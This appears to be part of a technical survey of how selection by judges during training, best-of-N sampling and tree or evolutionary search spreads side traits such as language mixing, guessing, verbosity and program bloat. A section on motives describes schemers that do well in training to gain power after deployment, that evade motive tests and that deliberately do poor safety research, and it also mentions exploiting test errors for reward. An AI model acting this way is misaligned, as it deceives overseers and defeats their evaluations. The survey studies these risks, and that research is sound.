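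The evidence on mixing itself is weaker. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), models that reasoned in English but kept key terms in Korean usually did better than models that used only one of the languages. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, analyzed more than 80,000 pieces of model reasoning. Reasoning mainly in English was associated with correct answers, and frequent switching with wrong ones. In a separate set of 7,000, how often models switched was not significantly related to accuracy after they adjusted for question difficulty.

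A problem's difficulty can affect both how often an unwanted trait appears and how good the output is. Wang and colleagues found that models mix languages more on harder problems, which they also get wrong more often. Pooling easy and hard problems can therefore make mixing look harmful even if it helps on each problem.

Overall, the evidence suggests that reasoning in a model's strongest language helps it produce correct answers, although many individual language switches accompany correct answers without helping to produce them. The benefit also depends on the task. Earlier studies summarized in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that forcing a model to reason in the user's language lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks but raised it on questions about the user's culture.

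### Reasoning that people find hard to read

An answer key checks only the final answer, so it does not directly reward clear reasoning. It is harder to establish whether unclear reasoning helps a model than to establish the same for language, because "unclear" covers several things, including unexplained symbols, missing steps and text that has no effect on the answer.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures whether the reasoning of Qwen2.5 models affects their answers, and whether a separate verifier can reach an unambiguous answer from the reasoning alone. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy but did not reliably improve either measure. Models trained with added rewards for both measures improved on them and reached the same accuracy.

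So these models could be accurate while using only reasoning that a verifier could follow. This is evidence against the first explanation, but it doesn't show which of the other two is right. It also may not apply to people, since a verifier model might follow text that a human reader can't.

For the largest commercial models, the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. One commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks that OpenAI's GPT-5 models picked up strange wording from the company's earlier o3 model through their training data, and that it has no benefit. If so, the strange wording accompanies good outputs only by accident. The same commenter warns that the published examples may be the strangest one in a thousand.

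### Guessing instead of abstaining

A scorer that marks answers right or wrong can be accurate about correctness and still give an honest "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study training that gives a reward of r for a correct answer and b for abstaining. They predict that GRPO, which compares each output with others for the same prompt, favors answering when pr is greater than b and abstaining when it is smaller, where p is the probability that an answer is correct. They tested this on grade-school mathematics with a small Qwen model that was right 70% of the time when it answered. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the break-even reward for abstaining is therefore about 0.70.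 In every run where pr exceeded b, the model still answered more than a fifth of the problems at the end. Right-or-wrong scoring sets b to zero, so it favors answering whenever the model has any chance of being correct.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. It compared models that were only told to abstain when uncertain with models trained with a right-or-wrong reward.

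| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |

Both models stopped abstaining, but only Qwen gave wrong answers more often. Llama had rarely abstained before, so its gain in knowledge or recall outweighed the extra guesses.

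Qwen's attempt rate rose more than the slope predicts. Before training, Qwen attempted an answer in all of its correct outputs, by definition, and in 58% of the others, which gives a slope of 0.42. Correct answers rose by 14 points, so attempts should have risen by about 6 points, but they rose by 32.5. As with language mixing, the pooled slope is only a rough guide, but training probably also spread guessing from questions where it earned reward to questions where it did not. If every output for a question is either wrong or an abstention, all of them score zero, so GRPO does not favor either.

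Suppressing guesses shows whether they help produce correct answers. When Gao and colleagues scored wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0, Llama abstained on 54% of questions. Wrong answers fell from 44% to 12%, but correct ones also fell, from 56% to 35%. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), abstentions earned as much as correct answers. A Qwen3-8B model then abstained on 55% of questions in one factual dataset and 28% in a graduate-level science test, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. Both results support the first explanation, since some guesses are right and a model that guesses less therefore gets fewer answers right.

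Unanswerable questions are different, because no guess can be right. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on competition problems that all had answers, then tested them on mathematics problems that lacked necessary information or contained contradictions. The models refused at most 8% of these. Attempting an answer had accompanied success in training, and the models kept doing it on problems where it could not succeed. This fits the explanation that the trait and success were paired by accident.

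Song and colleagues removed the pairing by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the models for refusing them. On the researchers' own test of unanswerable problems, three of the models then refused 73% to 90%, while the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, refused only 1%. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 answerable problems stayed the same for the three Qwen models and fell by 3 points for Llama. It fell more on some other tests, by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The models evidently learned to refuse some problems they could have solved.

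### Motives as traits: an argument, not a measurement

A motive is a trait of the model that produces an output, and different motives can lead to the same correct answer. Researchers can't yet measure motives reliably enough to compute a slope, so the following discussion relies on argument.

In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*. It describes an AI system as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, which are internal computations that influence the system's actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind actions that earn a high reward, so a pattern gains influence through the behavior it causes. A *motivation* is a pattern that favors actions the system predicts will bring about a particular result.

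Mallen and Shlegeris predict which motivations gain influence by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. A coding assistant's actions determine whether the program works, which determines the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence after deployment. They then ask whether pursuing a given goal would also lead to selection. Suppose a system wants a high number in the file that records its rewards. If it edits the file without affecting the reward used in training, that motivation gains no influence. If its best option is to write programs that pass the tests, the recorded number and the actual reward both rise, and training strengthens the motivation. A motivation to seek something that correlates with being selected can therefore be selected too, if the system pursues it through something that causes selection.

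Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish three groups of motivations that can earn the highest reward:

- *Fitness-seekers* want selection itself or something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that selection makes possible, such as power after deployment, and they perform well in training in order to get there.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrow motives, such as a drive to pass tests in coding tasks and a drive to please users in conversation, which together produce high-scoring behavior.

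Suppose an accurate test suite accepts only working programs. A fitness-seeker writes a working program to earn the reward, a schemer writes one to be deployed, and a kludge writes one because its coding motives favor passing tests. A system that simply wants to help the user also writes one. All four programs pass, and the tests don't measure why each system wrote its program.

In the Price equation, the four motives have equal weights if they lead to working programs equally often, so selection doesn't change their proportions relative to one another. It only removes motives that make programs fail. An accurate judge therefore neither filters out schemers nor favors them over helpful systems. A flawed judge can favor schemers, because it may reward behavior that a helpful system would avoid.

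Even an accurate judge would favor a motive that leads to better work. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a system with narrow motives does poorly on unfamiliar tasks, because training has given it no suitable habits for them. A fitness-seeker or schemer that understands what earns reward can pursue it on any task. If they are right, these general motives will tend to accompany better outputs when training tasks are varied, because they help the system do better work. But a schemer may sacrifice reward for its other aims, for example by deliberately doing poor safety research, and training would then weaken its motives.

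Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges could behave differently after deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to seek long-term power and fitness-seekers to keep doing whatever is rewarded locally, which makes fitness-seekers easier to control. A kludge's behavior depends on its particular motives. Developers could test for reward-seekers by credibly offering a system a high reward for harmful behavior and seeing whether it accepts. A schemer that recognized the test would refuse in order to be deployed, so repeated testing might remove reward-seekers and leave schemers.

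When several motives score equally well, something other than the judge determines which one a system ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris call these other influences the prior, which includes what a network learned before reinforcement learning and which computations are simple for it to represent. One argument about the prior is that a randomly chosen high-scoring system would probably be a schemer, because a vast number of different long-term goals would all lead to scheming. A commenter objected that counting goals shows nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. This objection seems right, since training doesn't draw goals at random. Other considerations count against scheming. For example, a schemer has to work out why performing well serves its goal, and training that rewards speed could favor systems that skip this step.

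Another objection is that the model leaves out reflection. A system that thinks about its own goals may revise them in ways that have little to do with what training rewarded. In a later clarification, Mallen accepted this and wrote that reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen also expects motives to change during deployment, especially if systems gain lasting memory and communicate with one another, much as culture has shaped human motives in ways that natural selection doesn't explain.

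The clarification also gives a reason to distinguish between motives that produce the same behavior in training. If a model exploits errors in its tests because it wants reward in general, a more capable version might look for reward in new and dangerous ways. If the model exploits those errors out of a few narrow habits, it is less likely to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently.

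## Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N is the simplest procedure that makes a trait more common when the trait is linked to good outputs. It involves no training. For each prompt, the system draws N outputs independently and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps between them. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to work out where in the ranking the winner comes from. If all possible outputs are arranged by score along a line from 0 to 1, each with a segment as long as its probability, then drawing an output is the same as picking a random point on the line. All N points fall below a level u with probability u^N, so the winner comes from the generator's top 5% with probability 1 − 0.95^N. That is 19% for N = 4, 56% for N = 16 and over 99% for N = 100.

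### The shift for a normally distributed trait

Suppose that quality and the trait are jointly normal among the answers to one prompt, with correlation ρ. Let Z be quality, measured in standard deviations above its average, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the trait T. Then

T = μ + ρσZ + σ√(1 − ρ²) ε,

where ε is a standard normal variable independent of Z. It stands for everything about the trait that quality does not predict. An accurate judge returns the output with the largest Z. That choice carries no information about ε, which therefore still averages zero among the returned outputs. This leaves

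change in average T = ρ × σ × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. It is the breeders' formula for a perfect judge, and a case of the general slope result, with m(N) as the gain in quality. The table uses a correlation of 0.3. Its last column takes answer length as the trait, for a generator whose answers average 400 words with a standard deviation of 100.

| N | Gain in quality, m(N) | Rise in the trait | Average length |
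|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 SD | 0.31 SD | 431 words |
| 16 | 1.77 SD | 0.53 SD | 453 words |
| 100 | 2.51 SD | 0.75 SD | 475 words |
| 1,000 | 3.24 SD | 0.97 SD | 497 words |

The formula doesn't require quality to be normally distributed. Because best-of-N uses only the ranking, an operator can replace each quality score with the value of the same rank in a normal distribution, and the system will return the same outputs. However, the average trait has to rise linearly with the converted score, and the operator has to measure ρ and σ within prompts.

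### Why each doubling of N adds less

Doubling N is equivalent to drawing a second batch of N outputs and keeping the better of the two batches' best outputs. The second batch's best output is better half the time, so the average gain is half the average gap between the two. This gap shrinks as N grows, because very high values of a normal variable become rare so quickly that the best outputs of different batches lie close together. The standard deviation of quality is 1 for a single draw and 0.43 for the best of 100. Going from one draw to two adds 0.56 to average quality, going from 8 to 16 adds 0.34, and going from 500 to 1,000 adds 0.20.

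*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats these diminishing returns as a tradeoff between reward and compute. The trait shift follows the same curve because it is a fixed multiple of m(N). Raising N from 16 to 1,000 requires about 60 times as much generation and multiplies both the quality gain and the trait shift by 1.8.

The same curve relates best-of-N to reinforcement learning. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-N approximates the reweighting by e^(r/β) described earlier, with 1/β growing roughly as √(2 log N). If quality is normal with standard deviation s, that reweighting raises average quality by s²/β. Best-of-16 raises it by about 1.77s, so setting β to s/1.77 gives the same gain. If the trait is linear in quality, the average trait also shifts by the same amount under both methods.

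### A yes-or-no trait

Many traits are either present or absent. Suppose 5% of a generator's answers have a condescending tone. In a common model of such traits, each answer has a hidden, normally distributed score, and the trait is present when that score exceeds a threshold, here 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that the hidden score has a correlation of 0.3 with quality.

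With N = 16, the hidden score of the returned answers averages 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53. Its standard deviation falls slightly, to 0.97, because the winners vary less in quality than ordinary draws do. The threshold now lies (1.645 − 0.53)/0.97 = 1.15 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal approximation, about 12% of the returned answers are condescending, compared with 5% of ordinary draws.

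| N | Share with the trait | Share predicted from the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 12% | 10% |
| 100 | 18% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 15% |

The slope of 3.1 percentage points per standard deviation of quality underestimates how often the tone appears in selected answers, because the tone's frequency rises faster at higher quality. The tone appears in 4% of answers of average quality but in 22% of those three standard deviations above average, and best-of-N sampling with a large N selects mostly answers of that higher quality.

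The system can return an answer with the trait only if at least one candidate has it. If a share q of the generator's outputs has the trait, the share among returned outputs is therefore at most 1 − (1 − q)^N, whether or not the judge is accurate. For the condescending tone at N = 16, this limit is 56%, which is too high to be of much use. For a trait that appears once in a million outputs, the limit is 0.1% even at N = 1,000.

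### Pass-or-fail judges and ties

A judge that only passes or fails outputs can't choose among the candidates that pass. The generator from the first section solves 40% of problems and uses dense notation in 60% of its correct solutions. With 16 draws, at least one solution is correct 99.97% of the time, and about six are correct on average. The answer key gives all the correct solutions the same score, so the tie-breaking rule determines which one the user sees.

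If the system chooses randomly among the correct solutions, the share of dense notation stays at 60%. Suppose instead that it returns the shortest correct solution, and that dense solutions are always shorter than plain ones. It then returns a dense solution whenever at least one correct candidate is dense, which happens 99% of the time. If it returns the longest correct solution, the share of dense notation drops to 6%, although correctness is identical in all three cases.

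Some tie-breaking rules are accidental. A system that generates candidates in parallel and returns the first one to pass will favor short outputs because they finish sooner. An auditor should therefore examine both the judge and the code that handles ties.

### How far the outputs drift from the generator

Researchers often summarize the effect of selection as *drift*, the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's own. To compute it, take the logarithm of each output's weight w and average over the returned outputs. Without ties, w = N·U^(N−1), where U is the output's position in the ranking from 0 to 1. The logarithm of U averages −1/N over the returned outputs, so

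drift = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have used it as if it were exact. The difference can be large when outputs repeat or tie. In their example, a generator has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At most, best-of-N returns the good one every time, so drift never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For the generator that solves 40% of problems, drift under random tie-breaking levels off at log(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats.

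Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, examine how much best-of-N improves outputs relative to its drift. They measure improvement by the *win rate*, the probability that the returned output beats a fresh output from the generator. Without ties, the win rate is N/(N + 1), because the N candidates and the fresh output are all equally likely to be the best. They also derive the highest win rate that any method could reach with the same drift. Best-of-N comes within one percentage point of this maximum at N = 2, and closer for larger N.

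Best-of-N can greatly change a trait other than quality while adding little to the total drift, because drift combines every kind of change into one number. Raising the rate of condescending tone from 5% to 12% requires only 0.04 nats by itself, about 2% of the 1.84 nats that the formula gives for N = 16. Beirami and colleagues suggest that a bound on drift could help compliance teams keep a system close to a safe generator, but a team that monitored only the total would miss this change.

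Keeping drift low works against keeping the trait constant. Reweighting outputs by quality alone raises average quality with the least drift. It leaves the mix of outputs at each quality level unchanged, including the share with the trait, so if the trait is correlated with quality, its average shifts as quality rises. Holding that average fixed requires changing the mix too, which adds drift. If quality and the trait are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the minimum drift for a given rise in average quality is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large when the trait's average is held fixed. This is 10% more drift at a correlation of 0.3 and more than five times as much at 0.9.

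The trait shift can still be small if the correlation is small. Gui and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on dialogue and summarization. They treated an existing reward model as the ground truth and used it to relabel all the preferences, so their judge was accurate by construction. Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with little change in average response length. Choosing the best of eight draws raises normally distributed quality by an average of 1.42 standard deviations, so length must have changed little with quality for that generator and judge.

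Other methods lengthened responses much more. Gui and colleagues trained models with DPO and IPO, two algorithms that learn from pairs of better and worse responses. At similar win rates, some of these models nearly doubled the average length, and the estimates of KL divergence did not reflect these differences. Part of the lengthening came from the training objective itself. An IPO-style objective trained on the best and worst of eight samples mainly controls how much likelier the better response is than the worse one. Training can satisfy it by making both less likely, and the freed probability tended to go to very long responses. Longer outputs after this kind of training are therefore not enough to show that selection favored length.

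### When the judge is an imperfect reward model

With an imperfect reward model, a large N can make quality itself worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose a reward model gives correct answers a higher average score, but its scores for wrong answers vary more. Correct answers usually win when N is small, because the outcome depends mostly on the average scores. As N grows, it depends more on the extreme scores, and eventually a wrong answer scores higher than every correct one. Accuracy therefore rises with N at first and then falls.

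For normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong answers catch up at around

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.4, N* is about 23. If they differ by 0.3, it is about 260. The authors scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator with several leading reward models. Correct responses had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had a larger variance, and in some settings accuracy did fall at large N.

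Noise in a reward model's training data can have a similar effect. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that performance declined beyond N = 16 when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, a typical rate of disagreement among human annotators.

With an accurate judge there is no turning point, and the chance of returning a correct answer, 1 − (1 − p)^N for a generator that is right with probability p, only rises with N. Reducing N therefore improves answers when a reward model is past its turning point, but when the judge is accurate, it limits the unwanted trait and lowers quality somewhat. The section on defenses for the judge and the selection rule discusses this tradeoff.

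### What an operator would see

When an accurate judge selects for an unwanted trait, the trait typically becomes more common as N grows, while independently measured quality also improves. If the trait is linear in quality, the results for every N fall on a single line with slope b when the trait is plotted against quality. With a pass-or-fail judge and random tie-breaking, the trait and quality should level off together. If the trait keeps spreading after nearly every prompt has a passing candidate, the tie-breaking rule is probably the reason.

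Operators can test every N with one large pool of outputs per prompt. They repeatedly pick N outputs from the pool at random and record the winner, as Yano and colleagues did 1,000 times for each N. The number of prompts matters more than the number of repeats. An operator who collects one answer per prompt needs roughly 220 answers at each N for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% at N = 1 to 12% at N = 16, and nearly 800 to detect the rise to 9% at N = 4.

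A flawed reward model can also improve quality before its turning point, so improving quality doesn't prove that the judge is accurate. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports an experiment on 1,000 prompts in which the average true reward rose with N, but the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model rated as good also rose, from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. An operator should therefore measure average quality and count the judge's mistakes at each N.

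Few published studies appear to measure a side trait at several values of N under a judge known to be accurate. The length results from Gui and colleagues come closest, but they cover only N = 8. Studies of sycophancy do vary N, but mostly with learned reward models, as in the results of Shapira and colleagues described earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) selected among up to 32 responses with another such model, the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Two forms of sycophancy became less common under this selection: giving in to a user's wrong answer, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

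Sharma and colleagues also tried an ideal judge that always preferred truthful responses, with N = 4,096 and a generator instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the returned responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 75% under the Claude 2 preference model. The ideal judge would have picked any truthful response, so the generator had evidently written none in those cases. This experiment can't show enrichment of a side trait because the judge scored truthfulness directly. Any ground-truth score on factual questions has the same problem, since agreeing with a false belief is a wrong answer.

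Answer length, notation and tone don't have this problem, because correct answers can vary in all three. The data for a first test already exist. The 10,000 responses per problem that Yano and colleagues used come from a public collection of mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Anyone could use an answer key to select among these responses and measure how the length or style of the selected response changes with N.

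## Tree search and evolutionary search

Best-of-N selects once, among finished outputs, whereas tree search also selects repeatedly among unfinished ones, called *prefixes*. Each time the generator extends the prefixes, a *value estimate* scores them by how good the finished output is likely to be, and the search keeps some and prunes the rest. Once the outputs are complete, the judge chooses among them.

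When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the value of a prefix is the probability that the generator reaches a correct answer from there. An accurate value estimate ranks all prefixes correctly by that probability. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring prefixes. *Particle methods* randomly sample which prefixes to keep, favoring those with higher scores, and may copy a high-scoring prefix several times.

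### How a trait compounds with depth

A trait that appears in an early step, such as a language, a notation or a software library, usually passes to every continuation of that step. Suppose 10% of first steps have an unwanted trait, and prefixes with it survive each pruning 1.3 times as often as prefixes without it. Each pruning then multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.3. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after five prunings they are 1.3⁵/9 ≈ 0.41, and about 29% of the surviving prefixes have the trait.

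| Prunings | Share with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 95% |

The advantage can persist because the trait keeps helping, as when a generator that starts with a plan also writes better later steps. It can also persist because the search rewards the same advantage repeatedly. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu et al., 2025) describes a common particle method that draws survivors with probability proportional to e^r, where r is a prefix's current score. Suppose the generator from the first section settles on its notation in the first step. Dense starts lead to a correct answer 67% of the time and plain starts 25%, so their accurate scores are 0.67 and 0.25. Each round of drawing survivors, called *resampling*, multiplies the odds of dense notation by e^(0.67 − 0.25)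 = 1.52, even if the later steps provide no new information about the answer. Five rounds raise the share of dense notation from 36% to 82%.

Best-of-N with random tie-breaking could not raise that share above 60%, the share among correct solutions. Tree search can, because it discards plain prefixes that would have led to correct answers. A beam search that samples ten first steps and keeps only the best one produces dense notation 99% of the time. The value estimate is accurate here, since a dense start is more likely to lead to a correct answer.

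A particle method can avoid counting an advantage twice by weighting each prefix by the ratio of its new score to its previous score. Along any path, these ratios multiply to the final score divided by the starting score, so every correct solution gets the same total weight. With many particles, the share of dense notation returns to 60%.

### Hitchhiking

Geneticists have studied the same inheritance problem since Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974) examined how a spreading mutation affects nearby gene variants in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*. A favorable mutation first appears on a single chromosome. As its carriers multiply, they also spread the variants that happen to lie near it, even those with no effect on survival. Recombination, in which chromosomes exchange segments during reproduction, gradually breaks this association.

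Suppose the mutation arises next to variant a of a neighboring gene, and let A be the alternative variant. For close neighbors, the fraction of A's original frequency that remains after the mutation has spread is about

(c/s) × log(1/p₀),

where c is the rate of recombination between the two genes, s is the mutation's advantage and p₀ is its initial frequency. Maynard Smith and Haigh also calculated exact values. In a population of a million with an advantage of 10%, A keeps about half its original frequency if c is 0.5%, 13% if c is 0.1%, and 1.4% if c is 0.01%. Without recombination, A disappears.

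Tree search resembles evolutionary search without recombination, because prefixes never exchange parts. If all surviving prefixes descend from one first step, they all contain that whole step, including parts that contributed nothing to its score.

The link is weaker if later steps can drop the trait. Suppose that after each pruning, half the continuations choose their notation again, with the original 10% chance of choosing the unwanted one. After five prunings, the unwanted notation's share is then 16% instead of 29%. In evolutionary program search, a system may also recombine programs by showing a language model two of them and asking it to merge them.

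A trait can hitchhike even when it has no link to quality in the generator. If the best first step in one search happens to use dense notation, all the survivors may use it, while those in the next search may all use plain notation. *Genetic hitchhiking* (Barton, 2000) similarly notes that selection on some genes inevitably perturbs others that have no direct effect on fitness. Averaged over many searches, such a trait is no more common among survivors than it was among first steps. Selection shifts that average only when a trait tends to accompany high-value prefixes.

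### Drift and shared ancestors

A narrow search can also become uniform without any selection on quality. Suppose it keeps S prefixes, extends each in L ways, and then picks S of the SL results at random. The chance that a given prefix leaves no descendants is

C(SL − L, S) / C(SL, S),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) uses this probability to measure how many lineages one resampling step destroys. With four prefixes and four continuations of each, it is 27%. Lost lineages never return, so this search reaches a single common first step after about seven prunings on average. A trait unrelated to quality that appears in 10% of first steps is then present in every survivor in 10% of searches and absent in the other 90%. Biologists call such chance changes *drift*.

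Statisticians have worked out how quickly this happens in particle methods. Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler prove in *Path storage in the particle filter* (2013) that, if scores stay within fixed bounds, the most recent common ancestor of N particles is on average at most a constant times N log N steps back, however long the run. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) shows that, as N grows, the ancestry of a sample of particles approaches the Kingman coalescent, a standard model from population genetics. If two survivors have the same parent with probability c, the common ancestor of all N survivors is about (2/c)(1 − 1/N) resamplings back.

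With 32 prefixes of equal weight and independent draws, c, the sum of the squared weights, is 1/32, and all the survivors share an ancestor 62 resamplings back on average. Uneven scores raise c and shorten this time. If one prefix repeatedly holds half the total weight and the other 31 share the rest equally, c is 0.26, and two survivors share an ancestor about four resamplings back on average, instead of 32. Merging also depends on how the survivors are drawn. Jacob and colleagues point out that lineages do not merge under systematic resampling when all weights are equal, because its evenly spaced draws copy every prefix exactly once.

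*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied this loss of lineages in language models solving reasoning problems. Systematic resampling deletes a prefix of below-average weight w with probability 1 − Nw. The researchers replaced it with a method that tolerates unequal weights and therefore deletes fewer prefixes. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the final set of outputs contained a correct answer more often. Systematic resampling had evidently removed some lineages that would have succeeded. However, the weights measured the probability the model assigned to its own text, so the study does not show selection by an accurate judge.

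The value estimates in Giannone and colleagues' experiments were also inaccurate. Their reward model gave early steps higher scores than the eventual success rate justified, and the search narrowed to a few prefixes too soon. Early steps usually reveal little about whether an answer will be right, so accurate early scores would be close together and a particle method would remove few prefixes. Beam search would still drop the lower-scoring prefixes, however small the gap, because it uses only the ranking.

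Widening a search slows drift but hardly weakens selection. Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated that increasing a population from 10⁴ to 10⁸ would make neutral variation last 10,000 times as long if only drift removed it. With hitchhiking included, it would last only about four times as long. The 29% in the example assumes a search wide enough to keep prefixes with and without the trait throughout. In a narrow beam, one kind often disappears early by chance, and selection can then no longer change how common the trait is, so the average shift is smaller.

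### Program bloat

The best-documented case of exact evaluation spreading an unwanted trait comes from *genetic programming*, which evolves computer programs. The system runs each program, scores the result, copies the better programs and randomly alters the copies by mutation or *crossover*, which swaps pieces between programs. The score usually ignores length, yet programs grow far longer with little or no improvement in what they do, which researchers call *bloat*.

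Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, evolved programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection on the score, and traced the programs' growth in length to selection. They supported this with the Price equation, whose transmission term is zero if mutation and crossover add as much code as they remove. In that case, only the covariance between length and reproductive success can make programs grow.

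A short program and a longer one that behaves identically get the same score, so the covariance needs explaining. Langdon and Poli argue that search soon reaches a stage where most useful new programs only match the best existing score. A given behavior has many more long versions than short ones, so a search with no length preference finds the long ones more often.

For example, suppose that every surviving program has 20 instructions, and mutation adds two instructions half the time and removes two otherwise. If 60% of additions preserve the score but only 30% of removals do, and selection discards every program whose score falls, the average length is still 20 after mutation but rises with selection. Two-thirds of the new survivors have 22 instructions and one-third have 18, for an average of 20.67.

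The slope formula gives the same result. Programs that keep the old score average 20.67 instructions and those that lose it average 19.45, so the slope is 1.21. Selection raises the share of programs with that score from 45% to 100%, and 1.21 × 0.55 = 0.67. Programs therefore grow by two-thirds of an instruction per generation on average, although every survivor has the same score.

Programs can keep growing for many generations. Langdon's *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* reports that program length grew roughly as the number of generations to the power 1.2 to 1.5 over the first 50 generations. In tests of up to 600 generations, growth reached the predicted quadratic rate on continuous problems, but population convergence limited it on discrete ones.

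### Rival explanations of bloat

Researchers disagree about why longer programs keep their scores more often. One explanation is that useless code protects a program, because a random change is less likely to hit an important instruction when there are many unimportant ones. *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) tests this with a simulated population of competing programs. A short program dominated at first, but after 20,000 generations increasingly long mutants displaced it. In that run, each program could mutate only once. When every instruction had its own chance of changing, extra code no longer protected the important instructions, and longer programs lost their advantage.

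This is good evidence that protection can cause bloat, but protection may not be the main cause elsewhere. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* tests the protective account in various experiments and finds it incomplete. Like Langdon and Poli, it attributes bloat mainly to how scores are distributed among possible programs. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) makes a related argument about programs written as lists of instructions. On average, longer random programs need fewer edits to become correct, so selection favors length. In its experiments, programs grew steadily even though the system added and removed instructions equally often.

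A third explanation is that repeated crossover spreads out program lengths, producing many very short programs without changing the average. If a program needs some minimum size to score well, selection removes the short ones and the average rises. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) describes Dignum and Poli's model of this process and notes that growth should be faster if crossover spreads out the lengths before selection begins. Crossover can't explain growth in systems that use only mutation, such as the later version of the ant experiment.

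All these explanations require selection, and the evidence that selection is necessary is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation. The same 2024 paper cites experiments by Tackett in which average growth was proportional to selection pressure and stopped when the system ignored scores. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) followed populations for thousands of generations, until every program had the same score for tens or hundreds of generations at a time. Length then rose and fell like a random walk, because there were no differences in score to select on.

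One possible remedy for bloat is to measure the covariance between length and success and then cancel it. The section on defenses for the judge and the selection rule covers this method, called covariant parsimony pressure.

### Program search with language models

Newer systems replace random mutation with a language model that rewrites programs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 121 such searches of 100 rounds each. The clearest cases are mathematical tasks such as packing circles, where a program can measure the quality of a construction directly. In 59 runs on these tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.7 times as many numerical constants.

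Program length barely changed on programming-contest tasks, but the starting programs were already large. Those tasks are also weaker evidence about accurate judges, because two of the four search systems often improved the public score without improving the score on hidden tests.

Across all tasks, edits that added a component while keeping the existing code were 1.21 times as common in the ancestry of the winning programs as among all edits. This fits selection for longer programs, but the study had no runs with random selection, so the language models might have lengthened the programs anyway. On the mathematical tasks, a typical winner was only six edits from the starting program, which left few opportunities for an advantage to compound.

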